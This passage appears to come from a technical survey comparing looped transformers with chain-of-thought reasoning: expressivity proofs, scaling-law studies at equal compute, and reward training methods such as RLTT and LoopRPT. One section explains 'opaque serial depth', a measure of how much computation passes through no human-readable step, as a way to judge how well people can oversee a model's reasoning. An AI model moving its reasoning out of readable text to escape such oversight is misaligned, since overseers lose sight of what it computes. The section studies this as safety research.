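Here CoT(*t*) is the set of problems a transformer can solve by writing *t* tokens, TIME(*t*) is the set a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and ⊆ means "is contained in". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If *t* can be any polynomial in *n*, both ends of the relation become P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so the transformer can solve exactly those problems. About *n* tokens are enough to recognise any regular language. In the cup problem, for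 instance, the model can write down the new order after each shuffle.

In the proof that transformers can do this much, the model writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. The proof assumes idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching earlier positions, and a slightly more flexible way of rescaling vectors than real models use. The upper limit doesn't depend on these assumptions.

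Li and colleagues proved the related result that a transformer writing *T* tokens can simulate any circuit with *T* gates. Each token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the earlier text, and the feed-forward step combines them. Later steps read the recorded output as a fresh input, so the circuit can be far deeper than the network. The construction needs only a constant number of bits per number, with vectors whose length grows as log *n*, but it allows different weights for every input length.

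A short chain adds little, however. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer that writes only about log *n* tokens can't solve problems outside TC⁰ if it uses fixed-point numbers with about log *n* bits. There are only 1,024 possible chains of 10 yes-or-no tokens, so a parallel circuit can try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. With 1,000 tokens, there are far too many possible chains for this to work.

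### What loops add

By contrast, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that about log *n* loops are enough for both cup tracking and graph connectivity. For any regular language, some network can recognise inputs of length *n* by running eight layers log₂ *n* times, rounded up, and then nine more layers once. For connectivity between *n* points, the network runs 17 layers once, then two layers log₂ *n* times, then one final layer. Each loop doubles the maximum length of the paths it can detect between points, much as in the pointer example.

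These theorems use the same idealised attention as the chain-of-thought result. The connectivity network also needs *n*³ blank positions, more than a billion for a graph with 1,024 points, and some attention to later positions. It saves serial steps by doing a very large amount of work in parallel.

Extra depth provides this power whether or not the layers share weights. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 ordinary layers are enough to solve connectivity on graphs with up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for about two billion points. Current models may therefore already be deep enough for many problems that repeated doubling can solve, if they can do enough work in parallel. For some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, log *n* loops are probably too few, but a polynomial number of written tokens would be enough.

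Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model can simulate the written steps of a long chain of thought by running many more loops. They treat chain of thought as a kind of loop that adds one token each round. Their looped model updates many positions in parallel, but with the right masking of those updates, it behaves as if it were writing one step at a time.

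The result applies to deterministic chains of thought, in which the model always picks the same token given the same text, and the simulation needs one loop per written token. Simulating 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 loops, while Ouro normally runs four and Nanbeige4.2-3B runs two. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think their loops could replace a long written solution.

### Parallel problems and random choices

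*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the two methods by treating a problem as a graph of small operations. The graph's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, but the longest chain is 10. A written chain of thought can do one operation per token, so it needs about as many tokens as the graph's size. A loop can do all the operations whose inputs are ready at once, so it needs only as many rounds as the graph's depth.

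Their theorem uses classes called TCᵏ, which are defined like TC⁰ except that the circuit's depth can grow as (log *n*)ᵏ:

- Networks with about (log *n*)ᵏ loops can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ.
- Networks that write about (log *n*)ᵏ tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹.

If these classes differ, as theorists believe, loops can solve more problems in the same number of steps. In the theorem, the length of the vectors can grow polynomially with *n*, each number is stored with about log *n* bits, and each input length can have a different network. The theorem compares numbers of steps, not total computation. Each loop processes the whole sequence again, whereas writing a token processes only one new position. Xu and Sato argue that the two can still take similar amounts of time, because modern processors are better at large parallel calculations than at repeatedly fetching stored vectors.

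They tested small transformers on four problems that suit parallel computation:

| Problem | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 group elements, much like tracking cups | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Graph connectivity with 32 points | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Finding the fewest edits between two strings | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

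The looped models did much better than chain of thought at eight steps. With 64 written steps, chain of thought did slightly better on connectivity and edits, so the main advantage of loops here is that they need fewer steps.

Chain of thought has an advantage over looping when a problem calls for randomness. Suppose a model must estimate how many combinations of settings satisfy at least one rule on a long list. Checking every combination would take too long, but a program can estimate the total from randomly chosen ones. A model can run this kind of algorithm in its chain of thought because every sampled token is a random choice, whereas Xu and Sato's looped model makes no random choices until it produces an output token.

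They prove that with polynomially many steps, chain of thought can approximate some counts and sample from some distributions that looped models cannot. The proof assumes that some counting problems have efficient random approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. In their experiments, chain of thought also sampled more evenly from the valid ways to colour a graph, while the looped model sampled mostly from a smaller set. But the advantage comes from making random choices during reasoning, and generating text is only one way to do that. For example, Geiping and colleagues' looped model starts from random numbers, so the theorem, which assumes deterministic loops, does not cover it.

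### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The best evidence that it can comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on tracking a state. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of permutations, similar to cup shuffles, and recorded the longest sequence on which the best model of each size was at least 95% accurate. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four that their theory predicts for layers that don't share weights. Doubling the width of the vectors extended the sequence by only about seven permutations. However, the training data gave the correct state after every permutation, and ordinary text rarely provides so much guidance.

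Li and colleagues tested whether chain of thought helps only because the intermediate results give the model more to learn from. They trained some shallow transformers to write those results and others to predict them without writing them. On a task that combined permutations, the models that wrote the results did well, while the others mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Since both groups had the same intermediate results as training targets, the extra serial steps from writing them out most likely explain the difference.

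Reasoning in vectors seems harder to learn. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that removing the curriculum from a model's training lowered its accuracy on the logic test ProntoQA from 99.8% to 52.4%. Above a billion parameters, models that reason in vectors have also generally done worse than models that write their steps, and the gap has widened with size.

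LOTUS, a looped model published in June 2026, closed this gap at 3 billion parameters, according to its developers. It updates several blocks of blank positions in parallel over repeated loops, and each position is trained to predict the corresponding token of a written solution. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster than writing the steps out. Running the final vectors through the model's output layer recovered the written steps and sometimes other valid ones. Both the loop and the written targets were essential. LOTUS is good evidence that a loop can learn to carry out reasoning that people or other models have written down, but it doesn't show that a loop would discover such reasoning without those examples.

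### What a token loses and what it keeps

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) explains that a written chain turns the model's vector into a token at every step, while latent reasoning passes the vector on. Turning the vector into a token discards most of its information. In GLM-5, the vector takes up about 98,000 bits at 16 bits per number, compared with about 17 bits for a token. If a model working on the bakery problem is unsure whether the total is 85 or 75, it has to choose one to write down, but a loop could keep both possibilities in its vector.

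*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* argues that models good at exploring alternatives in their vectors tend to carry out exact steps less precisely. Writing "85" commits the model to one value, which helps if the value is right.

Written tokens also serve as memory. Each one adds a position that later passes can read, so a longer chain gives the model more room to store results. The expressivity proofs use these positions as the Turing machine's tape. A loop adds no positions and mostly updates the vectors at existing ones, so the model must fit its intermediate results into a fixed amount of space.

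Developers can sample several written chains of reasoning for the same problem, compare the results and score individual steps. Each token has a known probability that reward training can raise or lower, but the vectors inside a deterministic loop have no such probabilities. People can also read the written steps, although these may not accurately describe what the network computed.

### Opaque serial depth

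Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step, because people can read text but not vectors. An ordinary model with 100 layers may perform 100,000 layer steps in a row while writing 1,000 tokens, but at most 100 of them come between one readable token and the next.

Layers are a rough unit, since one layer can involve much more computation than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count simple operations on one or two numbers. Adding 4,096 numbers counts as 12 steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs. The opaque serial depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on the circuit's size to rule out a table of every possible answer. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so they calculated upper bounds.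 For Google's Gemma 3 models, these ranged from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a more specific rule. Their paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under this rule, a step counts as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, the model can produce only tokens it learned in this way, and developers have not changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a context of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

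*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

For a model with 100 layers, vectors as long as GLM-5's and a context of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Applying the rule to different ways of adding computation gives these approximate figures:

| Computation | Layer steps in a row | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 100 | 8,600 |
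| All layers looped twice | 200 | 17,200 |
| 1,000 written tokens | 100,000 | 8,600 |
| 1,000 vectors passed on without text | 100,000 | 8.6 million |

Looping twice would raise this model's opaque serial depth slightly above 17,000, the maximum that Sheffield and colleagues give for open-weight models that write a chain of thought. They note that even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth in depth. OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar comparison when describing Astra's depth relative to GPT-4. But passing vectors from one step to the next could increase opaque serial depth far more than a few loops would.

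*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows that a model's opaque serial depth can depend heavily on which steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that produces many tokens in parallel and refines them over several rounds. Its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the information it passes between rounds counts as readable, and 28.6 times if it doesn't.

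Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to be calculated before a model is trained, so it does not change if reward training later makes the chain of thought hard to understand. A low value means the model can carry out only a short chain of reasoning between tokens, but people may still be unable to follow the tokens themselves.

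## What looping gains at equal cost

In theory, a few loops can replace many layers, but running a layer again takes as much computation as running a new one. Whether looping is worthwhile depends largely on which alternative use of the same resources it is compared with.

A network that runs 12 layers twice has the same number of weights as one that runs them once, but it uses twice the computation, so a higher score may come only from the extra computation. A network with 24 separate layers matches the looped network in depth and computation but has twice as many weights, which may be the only reason it scores higher. A developer could also skip the loop and train the 12-layer network on twice as much text. The results reported for Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B don't isolate the effect of looping, because those models also differed from their baselines in training text.

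### Looped layers and separate layers

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi and colleagues compared *k* layers looped *L* times with the same *k* layers run once and with *kL* separate layers. On small artificial problems, looped layers did almost as well as separate layers. One task was to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. A single layer got 0% right when run once and 99.6% when run 12 times, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers. On arithmetic problems in symbolic form, one layer scored 24.5% when run once and 73.2% when run eight times, the same score as eight separate layers.

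Such problems can be solved by repeating a few operations, which suits a loop. Ordinary text also requires a large store of facts. Saunshi and colleagues therefore trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, using a 24-layer model with about 1 billion parameters as the larger baseline:

| | 12 layers, once | 12 layers, twice | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
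| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 |
| Questions answered from memory | 8.2% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 26.9% | 30.8% | 33.9% |
| Mathematical word problems | 26.7% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Artificial tests of reasoning alone | 35.7% | 51.2% | 47.5% |

Looping closed only about a third of the gap in perplexity and in questions answered from memory. It closed over half of the gap on questions about a supplied text. On the last two groups, the looped model outperformed a model with twice as many layers.

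The looped models' lead on word problems did not hold across configurations. Eight layers run three times scored 28.4% and four layers run six times scored 24.8%, both below the 24-layer model. A version that looped only its middle layers had a perplexity of 7.81, better than the fully looped model's, but scored just 28.3% on word problems. The lead on the artificial tests was much more consistent. Even four layers run six times scored 56.9%, with a sixth as many layers as the 24-layer model.

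### Storing facts and working things out

These results suggest that loops help a model use information but not store it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, tested the two abilities separately. They call the extra depth from repeating layers "virtual logical depth".

To measure storage, they trained small models to memorise a sequence of 640,000 random numbers, which contains about 10 million bits of information. They used how certain a model's predictions became to estimate how much it had memorised. Larger models memorised more, but repeating the layers made almost no difference. This agrees with the memorisation tests by Zhu and colleagues, the separate team that built Ouro.

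To measure reasoning, the virtual-depth team generated 500,000 arithmetic word problems with up to 15 operations each. The models wrote out their solutions step by step. On new problems with exactly 15 operations, a 4-layer model was right 46.3% of the time. Repeating its layers to reach a depth of 12 raised this to 62.05%, compared with 61.15% for a model with 12 separate layers and three times the parameters. The test had only 500 problems, so a 0.9-point difference is too small to show which of the two is better. More repetition did not always help. In one arrangement, accuracy was lower at a depth of 32 than at a depth of 16.

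Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, found a similar split in models trained on 14 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their 12-layer network could run each layer up to three times, with a learned rule for when to stop. They compared it with an ordinary 12-layer network of the same size and with a 36-layer network that needed about as much computation:

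| | 12 layers | 12 layers, up to 3 loops each | 36 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, bits per byte (lower is better) | 2.163 | 1.687 | 1.801 |
| Everyday knowledge, accuracy | 47.7% | 50.1% | 52.3% |

The looped model was about 6% better than the 36-layer model on mathematics and 2.2 points worse on everyday knowledge. The 6% is in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts the text of a benchmark, not how many problems it solves. Frey and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the small size of their models (about 200 million parameters).

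Some versions of the looped model also had extra learned vectors to look up, which added about 10 million parameters. The best of these versions reached 51.1% on everyday knowledge and 1.616 bits per byte on mathematics. This is further evidence that the looped model lacked storage capacity.

### How much one loop is worth

Larger studies fit scaling laws, which give a more general estimate than comparing one pair of models. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of parameters and the training text equal and let the computation grow. Its design always keeps the spectral radius below 1 to make the loop more stable. With 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model beat an ordinary transformer by 2.99 points on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks, and by 1.18 points on an extended version.

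That comparison is useful to a developer who has to fit a model into a phone's memory. Prairie and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of parameters, extra training computation is best divided between more loops and more text. But the benefit of more loops levels off. A model with 140 million parameters scored 7.5 on CORE with one loop, 13.5 with four and 14.0 with eight. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that *Parcae* does not show an advantage over ordinary transformers when developers can also choose the model's size.

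Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held depth equal instead. Every model in their main experiment applied 20 layers per token. Two layers at each end ran once, and the other 16 applications came from 16 separate layers, 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. Computation per token was almost the same in all four designs, but the looped models stored only 61%, 41% or 31% of the weights. After 116 training runs at six computation budgets, the team fitted one equation for the loss:

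L = E + A(N₁ + *r*^φ N₂)^−α + B D^−β

Here N₁ is the number of weights that run once, N₂ the number in the loop, *r* the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. The fit determines the remaining constants. The important one is φ, which measures how much the repeats add. Running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks if φ were 1, and the repeats would add nothing if it were 0.

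The best estimate of the exponent was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore worth about 4^0.46 = 1.9 separate blocks. The model that runs 4 of its 8 layers four times performs like one with 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 layers, but takes as much compute to run as one with 20. In the team's own example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

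At equal training computation, the loss was higher by 0.03 to 0.06 with two loops, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. A difference of 0.06 means the model gives the true next token about 6% less probability on average. In a run with about 20 times the largest of these budgets, the four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 higher.

φ also depends on how the model is built and trained. Sending gradients back through only the last half of the loops lowered φ to 0.38, but the loss still improved because the saved computation was used to train on more text. Passing two parallel streams of vectors between loops raised φ to 0.65, and some two-loop models then matched or beat the ordinary baseline. The team did not give the baseline the same improvement, so the comparison does not yet fairly show an advantage for looping.

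### Paying for the loop in other ways

In *SMELT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to loop a model without reducing its number of weights. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Adding experts adds stored weights without increasing the computation per token.

Their recipe runs the middle half of the layers twice, so one 12-layer model performs 18 layer applications. To offset the extra computation, the team shortened each vector from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, which also made every expert smaller. They restored the lost weights by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288, and changed attention so that the KV cache stayed about the same size. The looped and ordinary models then differed by 2.9% in computation per token and 0.4% in total weights, and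 they trained on identical text.

Looping twice gave the lowest loss, 1.9257, compared with 1.9445 without looping, 1.9385 with three passes and 1.9360 with four. Under a fixed budget, each extra pass makes the network narrower, so these figures do not rule out that a third pass would help at the same width.

The team then trained pairs of models at four sizes, with up to 54 billion parameters excluding embeddings, and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. At 10²⁰ training operations, looping reached the same loss with 6.8% to 10.0% less computation, depending on the share of experts in use. At 10²¹, the saving was 14.7% to 18.0%. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 4% to 14% for the lowest of these figures and from 8% to 28% for the highest. Extrapolating beyond the data to 10²² operations gives savings of about 20% or more, but two of the three intervals extend down to zero. The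 savings are in arithmetic operations and may not translate fully into time, because loops have to run one after another.

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, studied the number of loops and the number of experts together. They replaced the power of *r* with a benefit that has an upper limit:

effective weights = N + κ₁N₂(1 − exp(−(*r* − 1)/κ₂))

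N is the number of active weights, and N₂ is again the number in the loop. κ₁ limits how much looping can add, and κ₂ sets how many loops are needed to approach that limit. With invented values of κ₁ = 1.5 and κ₂ = 2, running a block twice would add the equivalent of 0.59 blocks and running it four times would add 1.17, but no number of loops could add more than 1.5. The team fitted both forms to ordinary looped models with up to eight loops, then used them to predict the loss with 16 loops. The typical error was 0.009 for the bounded form and 0.031 for the power law.

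In mixture-of-experts models, both constants grow as the share of active weights shrinks, so additional loops help more when there are more experts. This is probably because the router can choose different experts on each pass. In a test with equal training computation, a looped model with 1.3 billion weights, 0.3 billion of them active, matched an ordinary model with 2.9 billion weights, 0.6 billion of them active, on reasoning benchmarks. The looped model saves this memory by doing extra computation when it runs.

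### Why more loops lose in one study and win in another

The table shows what each comparison held equal:

| Looped model compared with | Stored weights | Depth | Computation per token | Training text | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*: same layers, once | Equal | More | More | Equal | Better |
| *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*: separate layers | Fewer | Equal | Equal | Equal | Worse loss, better on some reasoning |
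| Zhu and colleagues (virtual depth): 12 separate layers | Fewer | Equal | Equal | Equal | About equal on word problems |
| Frey and colleagues: 36 separate layers | Fewer | About equal | About equal | Equal | Better on mathematics, worse on knowledge |
| Prairie and colleagues: ordinary transformer | Equal | More | More | Equal | Better |
| Schwethelm and colleagues: separate layers | Fewer | Equal | Equal | About equal | Worse loss |
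| *SMELT*: ordinary mixture of experts | Equal | More | Equal | Equal | Better loss |
| Chen and colleagues (mixture of experts): fewer loops | Equal | More | More | Equal | Better, with diminishing returns |

Schwethelm and colleagues replaced separate layers with loops, which left their models with fewer weights. *SMELT* suggests that this reduction could explain their result, and other evidence supports the idea. According to *SMELT*'s review of earlier work, Lee and colleagues trained looped mixture-of-experts models with the same computation as ordinary models but fewer stored weights, and the looped models also had a higher loss. Using a mixture of experts was therefore not enough by itself to make looping beneficial.

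But weights do not explain everything. The *SMELT* team also varied depth while keeping computation, total weights and cache size equal:

| Layer applications | Loss with separate layers | Loss with the middle half looped twice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9445 | 1.9591 |
| 15 | 1.9457 | 1.9389 |
| 18 | 1.9542 | 1.9257 |

At a depth of 12 layer applications, looping made the loss worse even though extra experts had restored the number of weights. That looped model had only 8 distinct layers. The looped model with 18 applications had 12 distinct layers, as many as the best ordinary model, and did better than all the ordinary models. The team trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but the pattern reconciles the two studies. A second pass through a layer helps much less than a separate layer, but it can help more than the slightly wider vectors that a developer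 gives up to keep compute equal.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues increased the number of loops partway through training and found that a standard transformer needed 1.36 times as much computation to reach the same loss. When each pass had separate weights, the figure was 1.55. But looped models usually rescale the vectors between passes and add the input again, and applying this step to a transformer with no loops gave a figure of 1.25. Much of the apparent benefit of looping could therefore come from this step, which any transformer can use.

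Looping had a clearer advantage when text was scarce. The same team trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, which encourages a network to memorise its training data. Adding loops increased the computation without adding weights, and the looped model matched the best loss of a carefully tuned ordinary model while using 2.2 times less computation.

All of these models were trained with their loops in place. Adding loops to a finished model without further training would take much less compute. Proponents of this training-free looping reported gains in 2026, but an October 2026 replication on larger Qwen models found none.

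### Whether reasoning improves more than the loss predicts

Anything that lowers the loss, such as a better training algorithm, tends to raise reasoning scores. Looping is a specific source of better reasoning only if looped models reason better than ordinary models with the same loss.

Saunshi and colleagues found signs of this by comparing a model that runs 12 layers once with one that runs 12 layers twice, at points in training where both predicted text equally well. The two models did about equally well on questions answered from memory, but the looped model did much better on word problems and questions about a supplied text.

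*SMELT* tested this more systematically. It used 96 versions of its ordinary models to fit a curve that predicts benchmark scores from loss, then measured how far above the curve the looped models scored. On average, they scored 0.9 points higher than predicted on a suite of 22 language tasks and 1.3 points higher on MMLU. The largest looped models scored 1.9 points higher than predicted on symbolic problems but only 0.1 higher on world knowledge.

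The excess is small and isn't confined to reasoning, since MMLU relies heavily on knowledge. Averaging the loss over all text may also exaggerate the excess. Looping saved 20.4% of training computation on code but 14.8% on web pages, so a looped model with the same average loss could have a lower loss on the kinds of text that matter most for a given benchmark.

Looping may mainly help models find relevant material in the prompt. Across all sizes, reading comprehension had the largest excess, at 2.3 points. On a separate set of 16 tasks, the looped models led by 0.9 points with no worked examples in the prompt and by 1.9 points with at least one. The team also tested a bracket-matching task, in which a model has to find the right closing symbol in earlier examples, and examined the attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer) that mattered most for it. On the first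 pass, this head gave 60% of its attention to the first token, which held no useful information, and 24% to the answers in the examples. On the second pass, the shares were 2% and 85%. This fits the results of Saunshi and colleagues, whose looped models gained more on questions about a supplied text than on questions answered from memory.

Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on word problems or artificial reasoning tests, and they say the link between their measure and reasoning is unresolved. Their models may have been too small to show a difference. By a rough calculation, training the 24-layer model in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* took 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, about 70 times as many as the largest training run in Schwethelm and colleagues' main experiment.

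Saunshi and colleagues also trained ordinary models with a penalty that made their layers more alike. These models gained some of the looped models' advantage on reasoning without worse perplexity. The penalty adds no loops, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from applying similar operations repeatedly rather than from extra computation.

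## What happens when looped models are trained with reward

If reward and looping improve reasoning by separate mechanisms, a developer should be able to gain from both. Zhu and colleagues made the first attempts to train Ouro with reward. They fine-tuned it on about 8.3 million examples, mostly in mathematics and code, and then applied GRPO and a related algorithm, DAPO. Neither significantly improved on the fine-tuned model.

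The Ouro team mainly attributes its difficulties with reinforcement learning to the model's early exits. Reinforcement learning needs many sampled outputs, and the fast software for generating them assumes that every token takes the same path through the network. Ouro, however, can stop after a different number of loops for each token. In one attempt, the team ran all four loops, worked out afterwards where the model would have stopped, and trained only the loops up to that point. When that point came before the fourth loop, the token had been generated with more loops than were being trained.

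Another attempt used four loops throughout, which removed the mismatch. Training went smoothly, but the scores still did not exceed the fine-tuned model's, so early exits can't fully explain the lack of improvement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such small models may have little left to gain after so much fine-tuning. They did not give an ordinary model the same training, so their result does not show that looping prevented the gains.

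### Where the credit goes

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame GRPO itself because it assigns credit only to the final internal state. The earlier loops still learn, so this is not literally true. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the last loop back through them, as in pretraining. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this more exactly: GRPO gives direct credit to the last loop, while gradients pass through all the loops and update their shared weights.

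GRPO has no term for the earlier loops' own predictions. Ouro can turn its vector after any loop into next-token probabilities, because it was pretrained to predict the next token after each loop. Under GRPO, loop 2 changes only in ways that help loop 4 produce a rewarded token, whether or not loop 2 predicts that token itself.

Williams and Tureci's method, Reward Latent Thought Trajectories (RLTT), adds this requirement. For an output of *n* tokens with advantage A, the update is

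(A / *n*) × Σⱼ Σₜ ωₜ ∇log Pₜ(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

averaged over the sampled outputs. Here *j* counts tokens, *t* counts loops, and Pₜ is the prediction after loop *t*. The weights ωₜ add up to 1. Giving all the weight to the last loop brings back the ordinary policy gradient.

Suppose a successful output contains the token 17, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 after the four loops. The network computes each probability from a raw score, and the gradient of log P with respect to that score is 1 − P. With an advantage of 1, the ordinary update raises the score by 0.2, and only at loop 4. RLTT with equal weights raises the scores at the four loops by 0.225, 0.175, 0.1 and 0.05, so the loops that gave 17 the lowest probabilities get most of the increase.

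However, RLTT does not identify which loops contributed to the result, because every loop gets the same advantage. If loop 2 made an error that loop 3 corrected, RLTT still trains loop 2 to predict the final token. The method is closer to Ouro's pretraining loss, which also combines predictions from all the loops. In their main experiments, Williams and Tureci weighted the loops' predictions using Ouro's exit gate, as pretraining does. Unlike in pretraining, the model generates the text it is trained on, and an advantage multiplies each term in the loss.

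An earlier method, LSRL, scored each loop separately. Williams and Tureci report that it decoded each intermediate state of Geiping and colleagues' model into text, which GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then graded. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.27 points, but the method requires an outside grader for every state.

*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) criticises RLTT for training the earlier loops on tokens sampled from the last one. The derivation of the policy gradient requires samples from the distribution being trained, and this condition fails for loops 1 to 3. RLTT trains these loops to imitate the last loop's successes and avoid its failures. This may still be useful, but it does not directly maximise the reward they would earn if they wrote the answers.

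### What RLTT gained

Williams and Tureci trained the fine-tuned versions of Ouro on problems from MATH for 140 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight outputs per problem. The larger model, with 2.6 billion parameters, had these scores:

| Test | Before | After GRPO | After RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 6.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
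| BeyondAIME, another hard mathematics test | 5.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPQA | 18.7% | 19.7% | 38.4% |

RLTT beat GRPO by an average of 10.9 points for this model and 5.8 points for the 1.4-billion-parameter one on the four mathematics tests in the table. The two methods were about equal on GSM8K. The choice of loop weights mattered much less than the choice between RLTT and GRPO.

These gains depend heavily on a limit on output length. The models could write at most 3,072 tokens on AIME and 2,048 on GPQA. Before any training with reward, the same model scored 64.7% on AIME 2024 and 52.7% on GPQA in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which presumably allowed much longer answers. RLTT's scores are well below both. The starting score of 18.7% on GPQA is lower than random guessing would give, so the limit probably cut many answers short.

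RLTT therefore seems to have taught the model mainly to finish in fewer tokens. On MATH-500, its lead over GRPO fell from 36 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 9 points with a limit of 4,096. Williams and Tureci did not test longer outputs, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain at the lengths reasoning models normally use.

Williams and Tureci stress that the reward depended only on correctness, with no bonus for short answers. But both methods rewarded brevity indirectly, because outputs during training could not exceed 2,048 tokens and a solution that ran out of space before reaching its answer scored 0. RLTT's outputs became much shorter than GRPO's, although GRPO's might have become as short in a longer run. Williams and Tureci also offer a proof that RLTT favours shorter outputs, but it assumes that training penalises the model's uncertainty at every token, and their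 stated objective has no such penalty.

There is better evidence that RLTT improved the early loops. The larger RLTT model scored 81.2% on MATH-500 with two loops, while the GRPO model scored 71.6% with four. A more direct test of the credit explanation, which measured how well the gradients from different outputs to the same problem agreed, gave mixed results. RLTT's gradients agreed more than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and BeyondAIME, but less on GSM8K.

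### Why vectors are harder to reinforce than text

Reward training compares different attempts at a problem. In the bakery problem, these attempts contain different tokens, each with a known probability that training can raise or lower.

A deterministic loop offers no such alternatives, because it computes the same vectors every time it is given the same text. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem, its internal computation is identical in all eight until the sampled tokens differ. Backpropagation can still change the vectors to make a successful token more likely, but training can't use the reward to compare two different internal computations that start from the same text. Geiping and colleagues' model starts its loops from random numbers, but its vectors soon settle near a fixed point, which probably removes most of the variation before the model chooses a token.

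Adding noise creates alternatives. Suppose a loop computes the number μ, and the software replaces it with *h* = μ + ε, where ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The log of the probability density of *h* is then

−(*h* − μ)² / 2σ² + a constant

and its derivative with respect to μ is (*h* − μ)/σ². If μ is 3, the noise changes it to 3.2 and the answer turns out to be correct, a policy gradient moves μ upwards. If the answer is wrong and the advantage negative, μ moves down.

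This is difficult because the noise changes so many numbers. Ouro's vectors have 2,048 numbers each, so adding noise after each of four loops makes 8,192 random changes per token, or about 8 million in a 1,000-token solution. Training would have to separate the helpful changes from the harmful ones using a single score. Choosing a token also involves many options, but usually only a few are plausible.

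### LoopRPT

*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this difficulty by scoring one token at a time. It adapts Reinforcement Pre-Training to looped models. The model predicts the next token of an existing text using its loops instead of a written thought, and the reward depends on how well it predicts that token after each loop.

They applied the method to Ouro's base models, using 4,428 competition problems with solutions. As in RLP, a slowly updated copy of the model, here called the teacher, serves as the comparison. The teacher picks out the positions where it is most uncertain about the next token, and training uses only those. The reward for stopping after loop *k* is

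R(*k*) = log Pₖ(true token) − log P̄(true token) − λ(*k* − *k*₀)

where *k*₀ is the loop after which the teacher would stop and P̄ is the teacher's prediction there. The last term penalises extra loops, and λ is larger for tokens the teacher finds easy.

Suppose the true token is 17, and the teacher would stop after loop 3 and gives 17 a probability of 0.5. The model in training gives it 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 after the four loops. With λ = 0.1, the rewards for stopping after each loop are −0.72, +0.10, +0.18 and +0.08, so stopping after loop 3 is best. With λ = 0.2, the reward for stopping after loop 2 rises to +0.20 while the reward for loop 3 is still +0.18, so stopping after loop 2 is better.

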